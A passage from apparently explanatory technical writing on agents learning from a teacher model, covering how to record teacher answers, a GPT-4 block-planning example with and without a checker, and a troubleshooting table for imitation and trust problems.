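- whether to check it before use;
- whether to keep using one already in use;
- which options the model may choose from.

A rule that seems slow to lose trust may in fact be checking the teacher's answers more often while still following most of them.

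The record should contain each answer as the teacher gave it, before another part of the system changes it. In one example, GPT-4 made plans for rearranging blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, but after a checking program sent back errors for revision, the plans were valid for 88. The second figure measures the whole system, so using it would overstate how far to trust GPT-4 without the checker.

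### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops improving at the teacher's level | Imitation still outweighs reward, as with the fixed-weight distillation described earlier, or the agent's own learner gets too little practice | Continue from a saved copy without the teacher |
| Performance collapses when the teacher leaves | The agent never practised in the states it now reaches, or the teacher used information the agent lacks | Give the agent that information and test it again |
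| The agent doesn't return to a recovered teacher | It has too few recent results from the teacher, or old failures still dominate the record | Make it follow the teacher for 50 rounds |
| The agent spends its budget on deciding whom to ask | Choosing a source costs more than a better choice gains | Replace the choice with a fixed or random rule at the same total cost |

If the saved copy improves without the teacher, the teacher was holding it back. If it doesn't, the agent may have reached the limit of the task or of its own learning method. An agent that never had a teacher can serve as a comparison.

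If performance recovers when the agent gets the teacher's information, the cause is an imitation gap, and more practice won't close it unless the agent can learn to find that information itself. If performance stays low, the agent probably needs practice in the states that follow its own mistakes.

The 50 forced rounds distinguish between two reasons the agent may fail to return to the teacher. If its reliance on the teacher rises afterwards, it needs to probe more often. If reliance stays low even though the teacher did well, the rule needs to discount old results faster.
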